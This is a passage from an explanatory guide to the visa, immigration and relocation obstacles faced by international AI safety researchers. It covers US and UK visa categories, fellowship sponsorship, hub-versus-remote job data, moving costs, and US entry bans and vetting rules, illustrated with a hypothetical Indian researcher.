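# Visa, immigration and relocation barriers for international AI safety researchers

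## How borders affect a career in AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm might come from misuse, malfunction, or a system pursuing aims its developers never intended. Technical researchers test what a model can do before release, study the inner workings of neural networks, and look for training methods that give developers more reliable control. Others work on policy, such as regulation, standards and agreements between governments.

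Several kinds of institution pay for AI safety work. Companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ their own safety teams. Some also pay outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI is funding external researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Nonprofits rely mostly on philanthropic grants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million) to ARENA, a London course for people who want to move into technical safety work. Universities support doctoral students and faculty, and a few governments run institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

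AI safety had perhaps a thousand full-time workers in 2025, a large share of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Many people who want to work in the field hold passports that give them no right to live in either place. Even after they get a job offer, they depend on several decisions by officials who have no view on the quality of their research.

### Visa, status and permission to work

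Under US law, a visa is permission to travel to the border and ask to enter, not permission to live in the country. According to the US Department of State's *Questions About Visas?*, archived in 2008, a visa does not guarantee entry, and a Customs and Border Protection inspector authorizes or denies admission on arrival.

When an inspector admits a traveller, the admission generates an electronic arrival record and gives the traveller a status, the legal category in which a person is present in the country. The status normally matches the visa, as Columbia University's *About Your Visa* explains to foreign students. The immigration service, USCIS, can later approve a change of status without the person leaving the country.

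A visa and immigration status can run out at different times. According to *Visa Status Stamps*, from Washington University in St. Louis, a visa can expire after entry without affecting status, but a person who leaves the country with an expired visa has to apply for a new one to come back. A researcher can thus live lawfully in Berkeley for years with an expired visa, and discover when she flies to a conference abroad that she needs a consular appointment before she can return.

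Work authorization is separate from immigration status. A visitor has a status but may not take a job. A student may work within limits. Others may work full time, but only for the employer named on their papers.

A first-hand account on the blog Nintil, from around 2022, describes a successful application for an O-1, the US work visa for people of extraordinary ability, in which USCIS, a consulate and a border officer could each have refused the applicant. The blogger was a Spanish citizen living in London. His lawyer filed a petition asking USCIS to approve him for the O-1 category. After USCIS approved it, he still had to get the visa itself. The US embassy in London had closed because of covid, so he travelled to Brussels, where he answered six or seven questions in an interview and got the visa. At the airport, an officer who could have turned him away asked for the approval notice.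 His arrival record then failed to update. He needed that record to apply for a Social Security number, and he could not get paid without the number.

His permission was also tied to a sponsor, the employer, school or programme that files or vouches for a foreign national and takes on legal duties by doing so. He could work only for the employer in his petition, and working for a second employer would have required a second petition. When an online magazine offered to pay him for an article, he had to decline the money. He warns that volunteering can also count as work if the position is normally paid. Someone with an open right to work can change jobs, found an organization or take freelance contracts without these restrictions. This matters a good deal in AI safety, where some researchers live on personal grants and have no employer to sponsor them.

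Visas also differ in how long the holder is meant to stay. According to the US Department of State's *General Information*, as archived in 2013, a nonimmigrant visa covers temporary visits for tourism, business, work or study, while an immigrant visa is for people who take up indefinite or permanent residence and leads to a green card. For many temporary visas, according to Nintil, applicants have to prove that they intend to go home afterwards, which is awkward for someone hoping for a long career in California. The O-1 is an exception because its holders can openly seek permanent residence while in the country temporarily.

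In the United Kingdom, the distinction between visa and status matters less in practice because a work or study visa normally includes permission to stay and sets the conditions on work. The other two distinctions apply there as they do in the United States.

### Five points at which a border can stop a career

Meera is a hypothetical machine learning graduate of an Indian university who wants to do technical safety research. She has an Indian passport and no right to work in any other country.

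#### A fellowship

Meera first tries for a fellowship, a few months of paid research under a mentor, which is a common way into the field. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the larger fellowships, has a cohort in Berkeley and London from 19 January to 10 April 2027 and offers fellows J-1 visa support if they need it. The J-1 is the US visa for exchange visitors, including research scholars. Eligibility for the research scholar category depends on the participant, the research site, the programme sponsor and the funding, according to American Immigration Council's *Practice Pointer* (2026). If MATS accepts Meera, a J-1 sponsor must then agree to vouch for her, a US consular officer must issue the visa, and a border officer must let her in.

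*MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for an earlier cohort, gave London as a fallback for people who could not secure a US visa. Meera would then need a British visa, and the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, would decide whether to grant it. A permission that covers only the first twelve weeks may also be too short, because about 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months.

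Programmes differ widely in the visa support they offer someone in Meera's position. GovAI, a policy research institute in London, offers sponsorship for a three-month temporary work visa in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. An applicant who needs the visa must stay for some time in the country where she applies, so Meera might have to give up a trip to a December conference to start in January. Anthropic's advertisement for its own fellowship, on a venture capital firm's jobs board, offered no visa sponsorship and required existing work authorization in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, which would exclude Meera before any official considered her case.

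Meera can still join SPAR, a part-time, fully online programme that pairs newcomers with mentors for three-month projects. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. She does one from Bangalore and doesn't need a visa.

#### A conference

A large machine learning conference accepts the paper from Meera's project. To present it in person, she needs a visitor visa from that year's host country, and a consular officer decides whether she gets one. The United States lets citizens of some countries visit without a visa under its Visa Waiver Program, but India is not in the program. She doesn't need an employer or a petition for this trip, so nobody with legal standing supports her application. The organizers can write an invitation letter, but the officer is still free to doubt that she will go home. If the visa comes late, her paper may still appear in the proceedings, but she misses several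 days among people who hire researchers.

#### A degree

Meera next applies for a doctorate in the United States. If the university admits her, it becomes her sponsor. A consular officer then decides whether to grant her a visa for F-1 status, the category for full-time academic students, and a border officer decides whether to let her enter, as before. F-1 status restricts paid work, so she would need separate authorization for a paid summer job at a safety nonprofit. To attend a British university, she would need a student visa from the Home Office, again with the university as sponsor.

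#### A first job

After her degree, F-1 status lets Meera work in her field for a limited period, known as OPT. To stay in the job after that, she needs a work visa. For most graduates this is the H-1B, which the employer files for. Most employers compete for a limited number of places, and a lottery determines which petitions USCIS considers. Universities and research nonprofits can file outside this limit, without a lottery. Meera's chances of getting an H-1B may therefore differ greatly between two safety organizations, even if the work is the same.

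An employer's willingness to sponsor a visa does not guarantee that a researcher will get one. In an advertisement for full-time staff, Anthropic offers visa sponsorship but cautions that it cannot obtain a visa in every case. For jobs in London, foreign researchers usually need a Skilled Worker visa. The employer must have a licence to sponsor them, and the Home Office decides whether to grant the visa.

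#### The right to stay

With a green card, Meera could change employers, start an organization or live on a grant. Researchers can file for themselves in some categories but need an employer to file in others. USCIS decides whether she qualifies, but Congress limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people born in any one country. A Spaniard writing on Nintil in 2022 expected a wait of around twenty months from first form to last. Someone born in India who received a card that year in the same broad category, EB-2, would have applied in 2014. The queues move from month to month, so those waits are out of date, but two colleagues with equal publications can still face waits that differ by years because of where they were born.

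Until her turn for a green card comes, Meera has to keep renewing a temporary status, and each renewal depends on having a job. The British equivalent of the green card is settlement, which the Home Office grants after a qualifying period of residence.

### How many people need a visa

We found no count of how many people in AI safety need a visa to do their work. The closest published figure is from MATS, which said in its call for summer 2026 that roughly 50% of its fellows were international. MATS gave the same share in its previous call. It had by then taken 446 fellows over four years, so if the share was about half throughout, about 220 of them were international.

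MATS does not define "international", and the label is a poor guide to who needed a visa. It could include a German who already has a green card, or a British fellow who worked from the London office and needed no permission. An American with a mentor in London might have needed a British visa without counting as international. The figure shows that a programme for people entering the field draws heavily on people from abroad, but not how many people had to seek a government's permission or were refused it.

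ARENA, the London training course, reports how many of the people selected for each cohort could not attend. For the course of January and February 2026, it selected 34 people from about 370 applications, and 9 could not attend. For the course of May and June 2026, it selected 35 from about 570, and 8 could not attend. (The same report also gives the number of offers as 30, which does not fit the 35.) Across both cohorts, about a quarter of the people selected did not attend. ARENA attributes this to a "mixture of personal circumstances", which could include a late or refused visa, a new job or a sick parent, so visa problems after selection kept away at most a quarter of the people selected for these two cohorts.

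The timetable suggests that visas may have played a part. Both cohorts had about six weeks between the decision and the first day, which leaves little time to assemble documents, apply for a visa and wait for the result. Participants in the first course came from countries including Russia, Turkey and Argentina, and in the second from India and Argentina. Origin is again a poor guide to who needed a visa, since a Turkish engineer may already have been living in London with a right to stay.

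Even fewer figures are available for staff. Ellis' *Center for AI Safety*, on a commercial site that restates US Labor Department filings, lists two labour condition applications for 2025 and three for 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It lists no filings of the kind that begin most employer-sponsored green cards. An employer files a labour condition application before an H-1B petition. The application can cover a renewal as well as a new hire, and it does not prove that anyone got a visa. The count also leaves out staff on an O-1, on student work permission or with a green card they obtained elsewhere. The filings show that a small safety nonprofit does sponsor people, but they are too few to estimate a rate for the field.

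*The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey of more than 500 active researchers, cites estimates that half of the US AI workforce and two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes were born in other countries. Safety researchers come out of the same graduate programmes, so their foreign-born share may well be broadly similar, but nobody seems to have measured it. Fewer people need visas than these figures suggest, because many of those born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents.

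All of these numbers also exclude people who never applied, such as those who lacked work authorization and read that a fellowship required it.

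## Deciding whether to move to a hub

A hub is a city or region with many AI safety employers, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Newcomers often hear that they should move to one. In the forum thread *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a job seeker who did not want to relocate said that the vast majority of safety positions would require it. One respondent acknowledged that some people have a family or partner to consider, but argued that AI is too important for anyone else to stay away because of where they would have to live. Whether that is good advice for someone who needs a visa depends first on how many jobs require a move.

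### How many jobs require a move

*Jobs*, a public list of AI safety vacancies, advertised 48 jobs in AI safety or AI policy between 20 February and 6 March 2026, not counting fellowships, courses, grants and work for other causes.

| Place of work | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Bay Area, or a choice of US cities that includes it | 20 |
| London, or a choice of British cities that includes it | 4 |
| Another city | 16 |
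| Remote, from any country | 6 |
| Remote, from the United States only | 2 |

Of the 48 jobs, 40 required the person to be in a particular place, and 24 of those were, or could be, in the Bay Area or London. Nine were outside the United States and the United Kingdom, including three at German universities and two at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit.

Researchers had little remote work to choose from. Of the 17 jobs the list tagged as research, two were open to people in any country. One was at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, and the other was at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The only remote job with "alignment" in its title, at the software company AE Studio, was for people in the United States, so Meera would still need a US visa to do it.

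The sample is small and covers only two weeks. The Center for AI Safety placed seven of the 48 advertisements, all in the Bay Area, and without them the Bay Area's share falls from 42% to 32%. Deciding which jobs counted as AI safety also took some judgement. Jobs that employers fill through acquaintances never reach a public list. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns that its board may underrepresent roles outside the United States and the United Kingdom, partly because its staff are less able to vet vacancies in other languages. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which serves a movement that many AI safety organizations grew out of, inherits any such slant because it takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and one other careers site.

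Remote technical research jobs exist outside the sample. In September 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board advertised a research lead job at the nonprofit FAR.AI, open to people working remotely, in Berkeley, or in Singapore.

Employers are more open to remote work than their vacancies suggest. In its 2026 directory, 80,000 Hours tags 16 of 45 AI safety and policy employers as "Remote, Global". But none of the three large companies in the directory, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has the tag, and together they had 95 open safety, policy and security roles. METR, which measures what AI models can do, has the tag, but its one advertisement in the sample, for a senior research engineer, listed only the Bay Area as a location. Applicants should therefore ask whether the particular job can be done remotely.

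### Why employers want people nearby

Some employers require people to work on site. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) is an on-site job in San Francisco. In an old forum thread, *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely*, a commenter reported from a single conversation that Anthropic wanted people in its California office at least 25% of the time. An American in Denver could meet a rule like that by flying in one week a month, but a foreigner would need a work visa even for that week.

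Other employers prefer a hub but will hire elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes international meetings on AI risk, advertised a remote events job but strongly preferred candidates in the United Kingdom, on the US East Coast or in the Bay Area. For one of its own recruiting jobs, 80,000 Hours preferred London, San Francisco or Washington but accepted remote candidates whose workday overlapped by a few hours with the British or American one. A researcher in India can overlap with London in her afternoon but would have to work late in the evening to overlap with California.

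Mentoring is a better reason to move early in a career than later. *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of...*, a forum post by a Sheffield resident, argues against living in hubs but makes an exception for people at the start of their careers, who gain from every chance to meet others. It also suggests, from personal impression, that most people overestimate the benefit of living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months. If that is right, a newcomer could get much of the benefit from a single fellowship.

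The same post concedes that some AI safety researchers benefit from hearing local rumours slightly sooner. In a fast-moving field, they can learn that another team has already tried an idea and failed. Access to computing power is a weaker reason to move, since researchers can use it remotely from any city. People abroad usually lack the money to rent it or a company's permission to work on an unreleased model, and moving to Berkeley without a job doesn't provide either.

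The acquaintances a researcher makes are probably the most important benefit of moving to a hub. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that its writer and a colleague, Oliver Habryka, had each worked at four organizations in the Bay Area's overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, and credits this mobility to the number of like-minded people nearby. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the current version of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, if he had not known one of his collaborators socially. Andy Jones wished he had moved to London sooner, though he was recruiting software engineers when he wrote this. All of these people moved and did well, and nobody collects accounts from people who moved, found nothing and went home.

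A work visa tied to one employer reduces this benefit. Meera would meet the same people as an American colleague but could accept fewer of the offers that followed.

### What a move costs and earns

80,000 Hours set pay for a recruiter by location, offering $136,000 to $176,000 in San Francisco, £84,000 to £109,000 in London, and £72,000 to £94,000 for remote staff outside the United States. The table uses the midpoint of each range, in thousands of dollars a year at $1.31 to the pound. Taxes are estimated for a single person, and rents are assumed to be $3,000 a month in San Francisco, £1,900 in London and $700 in Bangalore.

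| | San Francisco | London | Bangalore, remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 156 | 126 | 109 |
| Income tax and social contributions | 50 | 39 | 33 |
| Rent | 36 | 30 | 8 |
| Left for everything else | 70 | 57 | 68 |

Before paying for food, insurance and transport, Meera would have $2,000 a year more in San Francisco than in Bangalore. If those expenses are $20,000 a year higher in California, she would be $18,000 a year better off in Bangalore. Technical staff can earn far more than Meera. One London research job on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board paid between £100,000 and £290,000 depending on seniority, and near the top of that range rent hardly affects the decision.

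Few people can get a remote job on these terms, however, and the more common alternative is a local job. Suppose Meera's local job pays $3,000 a month after tax and leaves her about $28,000 a year after rent. The San Francisco job would leave her $70,000, or $50,000 after the $20,000 in extra living costs, so she would gain about $22,000 a year by moving.

She also has to allow for the chance that the move fails. Suppose she has a two-in-three chance of getting the visa, spends $2,000 on documents and travel before the decision, and would spend another $10,000 on moving. The job is meant to last three years, but there is a one-in-five chance that it ends after one. In that case she spends $15,000 on breaking a lease, flying home and finding work. These numbers are invented, and readers can replace them with better ones.

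| Outcome | Chance | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Visa fails | 33% | −$2,000 |
| Visa arrives and the job lasts | 53% | +$54,000 |
| Visa arrives and the job ends after a year | 13% | −$5,000 |

Her expected gain from these outcomes is about $27,000, assuming she keeps her job in Bangalore while she waits. If she resigns first and waits six months without pay, she loses $18,000 in every outcome and the expected gain falls to about $9,000. The move is worth trying at odds as low as 5% if she keeps her job, but she needs odds of about 45% to break even if she resigns first. The most valuable precaution is therefore to keep the job until the visa arrives.

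Losing a job after moving is harder on a foreign researcher than on a local colleague. A US rule in force since January 2017 gives most sponsored workers, including those on the H-1B and the O-1, up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. In the United Kingdom, once the employer reports that the job has ended, the Home Office usually cuts a Skilled Worker's remaining permission to 60 days. Two months is a short time to get hired, and the new employer also has to file sponsorship paperwork. A researcher who moves should therefore keep enough savings for a flight home and several months without pay.

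### Partners and children

Losing a partner's income can reverse the result. Meera's visa determines whether her husband can work in California. If he can't, and he earns $30,000 a year after tax in Bangalore, her gain of $22,000 a year becomes a loss of $8,000 for the couple.

| Researcher's visa or status | May the partner work? |
|---|---|
| US F-1 (student) | No |
| US J-1 (exchange visitor) | Yes, once USCIS approves a work permit |
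| US H-1B (graduate-level job) | Only once the researcher is well advanced towards a green card, under a rule in force since May 2015 |
| US O-1A (extraordinary ability) | No |
| UK Student | Usually yes, but since January 2024 only students on research degrees or certain government scholarships can bring a partner |
| UK Skilled Worker | Yes, in almost any job |
| UK Global Talent | Yes, in almost any job |

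The spouse of an H-1B holder can normally get a work permit only after USCIS approves the employer's green card petition, which can come years after the couple arrive. The rule allowing these permits stayed in force after the US Supreme Court declined in October 2025 to hear a challenge to it. That month the Department of Homeland Security stopped automatically extending most expiring work permits during renewal, so a spouse whose renewal runs late may have to stop work.

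Unmarried couples face a further obstacle in the United States, which gives dependent status only to spouses. The United Kingdom also accepts unmarried partners who have been together for at least two years. London can therefore be a better choice than San Francisco for a couple with two careers, even though the researcher would earn less there.

Children can usually come as dependants and go to school in both countries. In the United States, they lose dependent status at 21. The green card queue for people born in India is so long that a child who arrives at ten may turn 21 before the parents reach the front.

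Some of the downsides of moving are not financial. A commenter on *Meditations on careers in AI safety* advised a reader to include their own happiness explicitly in the plan, especially the possibility that a long and happy relationship would end. That seems right to us, and a couple should probably agree on what a move would mean for them before the researcher applies, since an offer with a two-week deadline would leave little time to work it out.

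### The case for staying

The Sheffield author makes the fullest case against moving. They bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield for £70,000, estimate that housing in London costs roughly three to six times as much, and can reach London by train in about two hours. Cheap housing leaves money for a longer job search, further training or starting an organization that might fail. Many of the author's friends in hubs work from home most days and go to two or fewer community events a month.

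One commenter on the post moved to Paraguay, where he saves 80 to 90% of his earnings. His consulting profits paid for the early work on a new organization, Sentinel. He concedes that he might have achieved more in the United States if living there had helped him raise more money.

Other replies favour hubs. One commenter argues that a person can at most cut her spending to nothing, whereas a move might multiply her earnings or impact by ten. Another, who returned to Melbourne after four and a half years in Oxford and London, suspects that their impact has dropped a lot, despite going to one or two conferences a year. They add that living outside a hub but in the same country and time zone as most employers is much less of a disadvantage than living in a distant country, where meetings are harder to schedule and far fewer employers will hire.

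A move doesn't have to be expensive, either. One European commenter spending a few months in San Francisco estimated the extra cost at about $1,100 a month, more than half of it for a desk in a shared office. The commenter lived in a very cheap shared flat and ate beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. Working there helped the commenter's productivity a lot, but the commenter wasn't confident it was worth the money.

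Another argument for staying is that people can build new hubs. *Say nay to the Bay as the default* argues that people can do good work where they already live, and its author was trying to build a community in Austin, Texas. Jones is sceptical because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, proposed to leave the Bay Area and the plan did not work out, although it had a better chance than most. The Montreal and German jobs in the sample suggest that a new hub is more likely to grow around a university or a well-funded institute than around people who agree to move together.

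Most people in this debate assume that a person can travel. The Sheffield author recommends living somewhere cheap and visiting hubs for conferences, between jobs or when raising money. Someone in Sheffield with a British passport can take a train to London. Meera would need a visitor visa for either hub, and an officer could refuse it. Staying in Bangalore would therefore isolate her more than staying in Sheffield would, so she has a stronger reason to make at least one long visit. A fellowship with visa support would let her spend three months in a hub and find out how much being there is worth to her before she gives up a job or a home.

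## Getting into the United States: bans, interviews and vetting

Anyone who needs a visa for the United States has to get through a consular interview and an inspection at the border, whatever the purpose of the trip. A conference invitation, a fellowship place or an approved petition only lets a researcher apply for a visa in the right category. Since June 2025, a researcher's nationality may also rule out a visa before anyone considers her case.

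### The application and the interview

The applicant first completes an online form, the DS-160, which asks about her work, education, family, past travel and recent social media accounts. Incomplete applications were a common reason for refusal in previous years, according to NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026), a guide for attendees of a large machine learning conference. She then pays a fee and books an interview at a consulate.

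The interview for visitors, students and exchange visitors is mostly about whether they will go home. Under section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, officers presume an applicant intends to immigrate unless she proves otherwise, as Gulf News' *Top 10 Asian countries with highest US visa rejection rates, and why* explains. NeurIPS suggests bringing a return booking and evidence of funding, family ties, and a job or course to return to. Many newcomers to AI safety have little of this. An unmarried graduate who is between jobs and living on a short grant could be an excellent researcher and still have a weak case. Telling the officer she hopes to build a career in Berkeley would weaken it further, but lying could bar her from the country for life.

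The presumption does not apply to the H-1B, and O-1 applicants do not have to show that they are keeping a home abroad.

Applicants cannot appeal a 214(b) refusal. They can pay a new fee and apply again, but they have little reason to expect a different answer unless their circumstances have changed, and they must declare the refusal on later forms. *FY 2024 Visa Adjudication Trends*, by the immigration services company Envoy Global, counts about 3.89 million temporary visa applications that met a legal objection in fiscal year 2024. Applicants overcame the objection in about 18% of them.

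The officer can also put off a final decision by refusing the visa for the time being under section 221(g) of the same act, and either asking for a missing document or sending the case for further checks, known as administrative processing. These checks can cover the applicant's identity, past travel or whether her work involves sensitive technology, a category that has long included advanced computing. The officer may ask for a CV, a list of publications and a description of the research. The law sets no deadline, so an employer with an approved petition may still be unable to give its new hire a start date.

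A traveller with a visa should carry the same evidence to the airport, because a border officer can question her again. An officer who finds her inadmissible may let her withdraw her request to enter and fly home, or may order her removal, which usually bars her from returning for five years.

### Entry bans by nationality

President Trump signed Proclamation 10949 on 4 June 2025, barring nationals of 12 countries and restricting those of seven more from 9 June. He relied on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners, and argued that these countries supplied too little information for screening (Federal Register, 2025). Proclamation 10998 extended the restrictions to 39 countries from 1 January 2026. The table is based on the State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026).

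| Nationality | Visas suspended |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Burma, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Laos, Libya, Mali, Niger, Republic of the Congo, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Yemen; also anyone using Palestinian Authority travel documents | All |
| Angola, Antigua and Barbuda, Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Dominica, Gabon, The Gambia, Malawi, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo, Tonga, Venezuela, Zambia, Zimbabwe | Visitor (B), student (F and M), exchange visitor (J) and immigrant visas |
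| Turkmenistan | Immigrant visas only |

The ban was still in force on 30 November 2026, according to Vanguard's *Full List* (2026).

Iranian researchers living in Iran cannot get even an O-1 visa, however strong their record. Researchers in Nigeria who are Nigerian citizens can still get an O-1 or an H-1B, but they cannot get a visa to attend a conference, take up a J-1 fellowship or study for a US degree. They therefore have to qualify for a US job without the American experience that helps other newcomers get one.

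Neither group has an exception for researchers. Dual nationals can apply with a passport from a country that is not on the list, so a Nigerian with British citizenship can use the British passport. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, as are participants in certain major sporting events. Officials can also make case-by-case exceptions in the US national interest, but a fellowship should not count on one. The ban does not apply to people who were in the United States or held a valid visa on 1 January 2026. People covered by the ban can still apply and attend an interview, but they will probably not get a visa.

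A related policy affects people already in the country. On 1 January 2026, USCIS put a hold on pending applications from people born in any of the 39 countries or holding nationality of one, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Proclamation 10998* (2025). The hold can delay a work permit or green card. It also applies to some people the entry ban does not cover, such as a Canadian citizen born in Iran. At least three groups of immigrants were challenging the hold in court by mid-January, and anyone it might affect should check the status of those cases before filing.

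Vanguard reports that consular officers can require nationals of listed countries to pay a bond, or deposit, of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 before issuing them a visitor visa. Ethiopia is on the list, although it is not under the entry ban. Paying the bond does not guarantee a visa.

### Pauses on immigrant visas

Two further pauses have affected immigrant visas, which are for people entering as permanent residents. On 21 January 2026, the State Department stopped issuing them to nationals of 75 countries whom it considered likely to depend on public benefits. The list included Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and Russia, but not India, China or Germany. The pause did not affect the temporary visas that most researchers use, such as the F-1, J-1, H-1B and O-1, according to MIT International Scholars Office's *U.S. Department of State to “Pause” Immigrant Visa Processing* (2026).

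A federal judge in New York struck down the 75-country pause on 21 August 2026. Four days later, Reuters reported that the State Department had paused immigrant visa appointments worldwide to train officers to judge which applicants might come to depend on benefits, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department Pauses Visa Applications for Nationals of 75 Countries* (2026). The ruling therefore led to few visas. National Law Review's *Immigrant Visa Interview Pause Continues* (2026) reports that a few consulates, including those in Hungary and Poland, had resumed interviews by October. The worldwide pause was still in place on 5 November, and the department had given no restart date, according to The Rio Times' *Dominicans Await US Green Card Interviews* (2026).

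The worldwide pause does not affect most researchers who get a green card through an employer, because they apply from inside the United States. It matters more to those who hope to move directly from abroad as permanent residents.

### New rules for interviews and vetting

Before September 2025, an applicant facing a long wait at home could often book an interview in another country. On 6 September 2025, the State Department told applicants for temporary visas to use a consulate in their country of nationality or residence. The 15 July 2026 version of the department's *Adjudicating Nonimmigrant Visa (NIV) Applicants in Their Country of Residence* (2026) says that those who apply elsewhere should expect a much longer wait, may find it harder to qualify, and will not get the fee back if they fail. The Spanish blogger who lived in London and collected his O-1 visa in Brussels would find that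 harder now.

The rule is especially awkward for nationals of countries where the United States does not run a normal visa service, including Russia and Iran. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Policy Changes Significantly Impact Consular Nonimmigrant Visa Processing* (2025), they have to travel to a consulate the State Department has designated, unless they live in a third country. A Russian with legal residence in Berlin can interview there, but one who is only visiting may not be able to show residence.

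Interviews are also much harder to avoid than during the covid pandemic, when many students and workers renewed their visas without one. The State Department ended most of these waivers on 2 September 2025 and revised the remaining exceptions from 1 October. Under its *Interview Waiver Update September 18, 2025* (2025), researchers renewing an F-1, J-1, H-1B or O-1 visa must have an interview, although some people renewing a full-validity visitor visa within 12 months of its expiry can still skip it.

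Social media checks have expanded in stages. The State Department began reviewing the online presence of F, M and J applicants in late June 2025 and added H-1B workers and their dependants on 15 December 2025. H-3 trainees and several smaller categories followed on 30 March 2026, then journalists and Canadian and Mexican professionals in the TN category on 1 October 2026. All of these applicants must set their profiles to public. The department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) does not list visitor or O-1 visas, but the department reserves the right to use any available information in any case.

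The announcement describes the aim as finding people who are inadmissible or threaten national security, but it does not define which posts would count against an applicant. A policy researcher who criticises the US government online therefore has to guess at the risk. Delays are easier to document, and the law firm Fredrikson (2026) relays reports of "immense backlogs" after the H-1B checks began.

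### Three applicants compared

Suppose Meera and two other researchers, Lukas from Germany and Tunde from Nigeria, are equally qualified and live in their home countries. None of them has a second passport or a US visa.

| | Lukas (Germany) | Meera (India) | Tunde (Nigeria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short visit | Usually no visa needed | Visitor visa needed | Visitor visas suspended |
| Visitor visa refusals, fiscal year 2025 | 12% | 22% | 57% |
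| Next visitor interview | Usually not needed | 14 months in Mumbai, 9 in New Delhi (August 2026) | Under half a month in Abuja (July 2026), but visas suspended |
| Student or exchange visa | Available | Available; 2 to 2.5 months' wait (August 2026) | Suspended |
| H-1B or O-1 visa | Available | Available; 1.5 to 2.5 months' wait (August 2026) | Available; under half a month's wait (July 2026) |

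The refusal rates come from the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*, and the waits are official figures that BAL, an immigration law firm, republishes.

The German refusal rate is weak evidence about Lukas's chances. Most Germans visit under the Visa Waiver Program, so those who apply for a visitor visa are unusual. They may, for example, have been to Iran or want to stay longer than 90 days. The rate can be similarly misleading for Canadians, who rarely need a visitor visa. Officers refused 53% of the Canadians who applied for one.

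The Indian and Nigerian rates are more informative, but they cover tourists and visiting relatives as well as researchers. They are also based on each case's status at the end of the fiscal year, so an application still in administrative processing may count as a refusal. Meera's chances could be better than average if she has a permanent job and a funded trip, or worse if she has just graduated.

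Meera may find a student visa harder to get than a visitor visa. *US visa refusals hit decade high*, from BUILA, an association of British university recruiters, cites a report that puts India among the countries with student visa refusal rates above 60% in 2025. That is nearly three times the refusal rate for Indian visitors. An offer from a US university therefore gives Meera much less security than it would give Lukas.

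Her wait for a visitor interview is longer than most conferences take to plan, but consulates release extra appointments and she can keep checking for an earlier one. Tunde's wait in Abuja is short, but that doesn't help him attend a conference because the officer cannot normally issue the visa. In September 2025, before the ban, the average wait for a visitor interview in Lagos was 15.5 months. Work visa waits also change sharply. BAL (2026) reported a wait of 6.5 months in Abuja in April 2026, compared with less than half a month in July.

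Tunde's most realistic way into the United States is therefore through an employer willing to file an H-1B or O-1 petition for someone who may never have worked there. For an H-1B, the employer also has to check whether the special fee for workers abroad applies.

### Leaving the country and coming back

Suppose Meera has finished a US degree, found a job in Berkeley and changed from F-1 to H-1B status without leaving the country. The student visa in her passport has expired, which does not matter until she flies to Bangalore for a wedding. To return, she has to apply for an H-1B visa in India, attend an interview and pass the social media check.

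At August 2026 wait times, she would wait about six weeks in India for an interview in Mumbai if she booked only on arrival. She can shorten the delay by booking before she leaves, but she cannot control how long the checks take after the interview. Her employer might let her work from India while she waits. If not, she could lose several months' pay because of a two-week holiday, while still paying rent in California.

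A new ban could also keep someone in her position out. The two proclamations exempted people who were in the United States or held a valid visa when the bans took effect, but not someone abroad with an expired visa who was waiting for an interview. The number of countries under restriction rose from 19 to 39 in less than seven months, and the first proclamation gave travellers only five days' notice. A researcher from a country that might be added next has good reason to skip a foreign conference, even if she is likely to get a new visa.

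A valid visa lowers the risk but does not remove it, because the government can revoke a visa after issuing it. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) reports that the State Department revoked more than 6,000 student visas in the spring and summer of 2025. Revoking a visa does not automatically end the holder's immigration status, so a student may be able to stay and finish her degree. If she leaves the country, though, she needs a new visa to return.

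Short trips to Canada or Mexico are a partial exception. Under a long-standing rule called automatic revalidation, many people with valid status can return from a visit of up to 30 days on an expired visa, even if that visa was for an earlier category. Meera could attend a workshop in Montreal this way if Canada lets her in and she does not apply for a new US visa while there. The rule excludes Iranians and nationals of a few other countries.

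## Joining a short fellowship or workshop

Fellowships of a few weeks to six months fit awkwardly into immigration law. Fellows receive a stipend for their research, but most are not employees of the organization that pays them. Immigration rules divide short stays into visits, study, exchange and work, so a programme has to decide which category it falls under before a foreign fellow can come.

### Business visits to the United States

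Business visitors enter the United States on a B-1 visa, though citizens of Visa Waiver Program countries can instead use an online clearance called ESTA. The State Department's *FACT SHEET* lists scientific and educational seminars and independent research among the permitted activities. If the guidance does not clearly cover a visitor's plans, the department advises applying for a different visa.

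A week-long workshop usually fits these rules. Participants attend talks and discuss research they brought with them, and the host pays for flights and hotel rooms. A three-month fellowship fits less easily, mainly because it pays a stipend.

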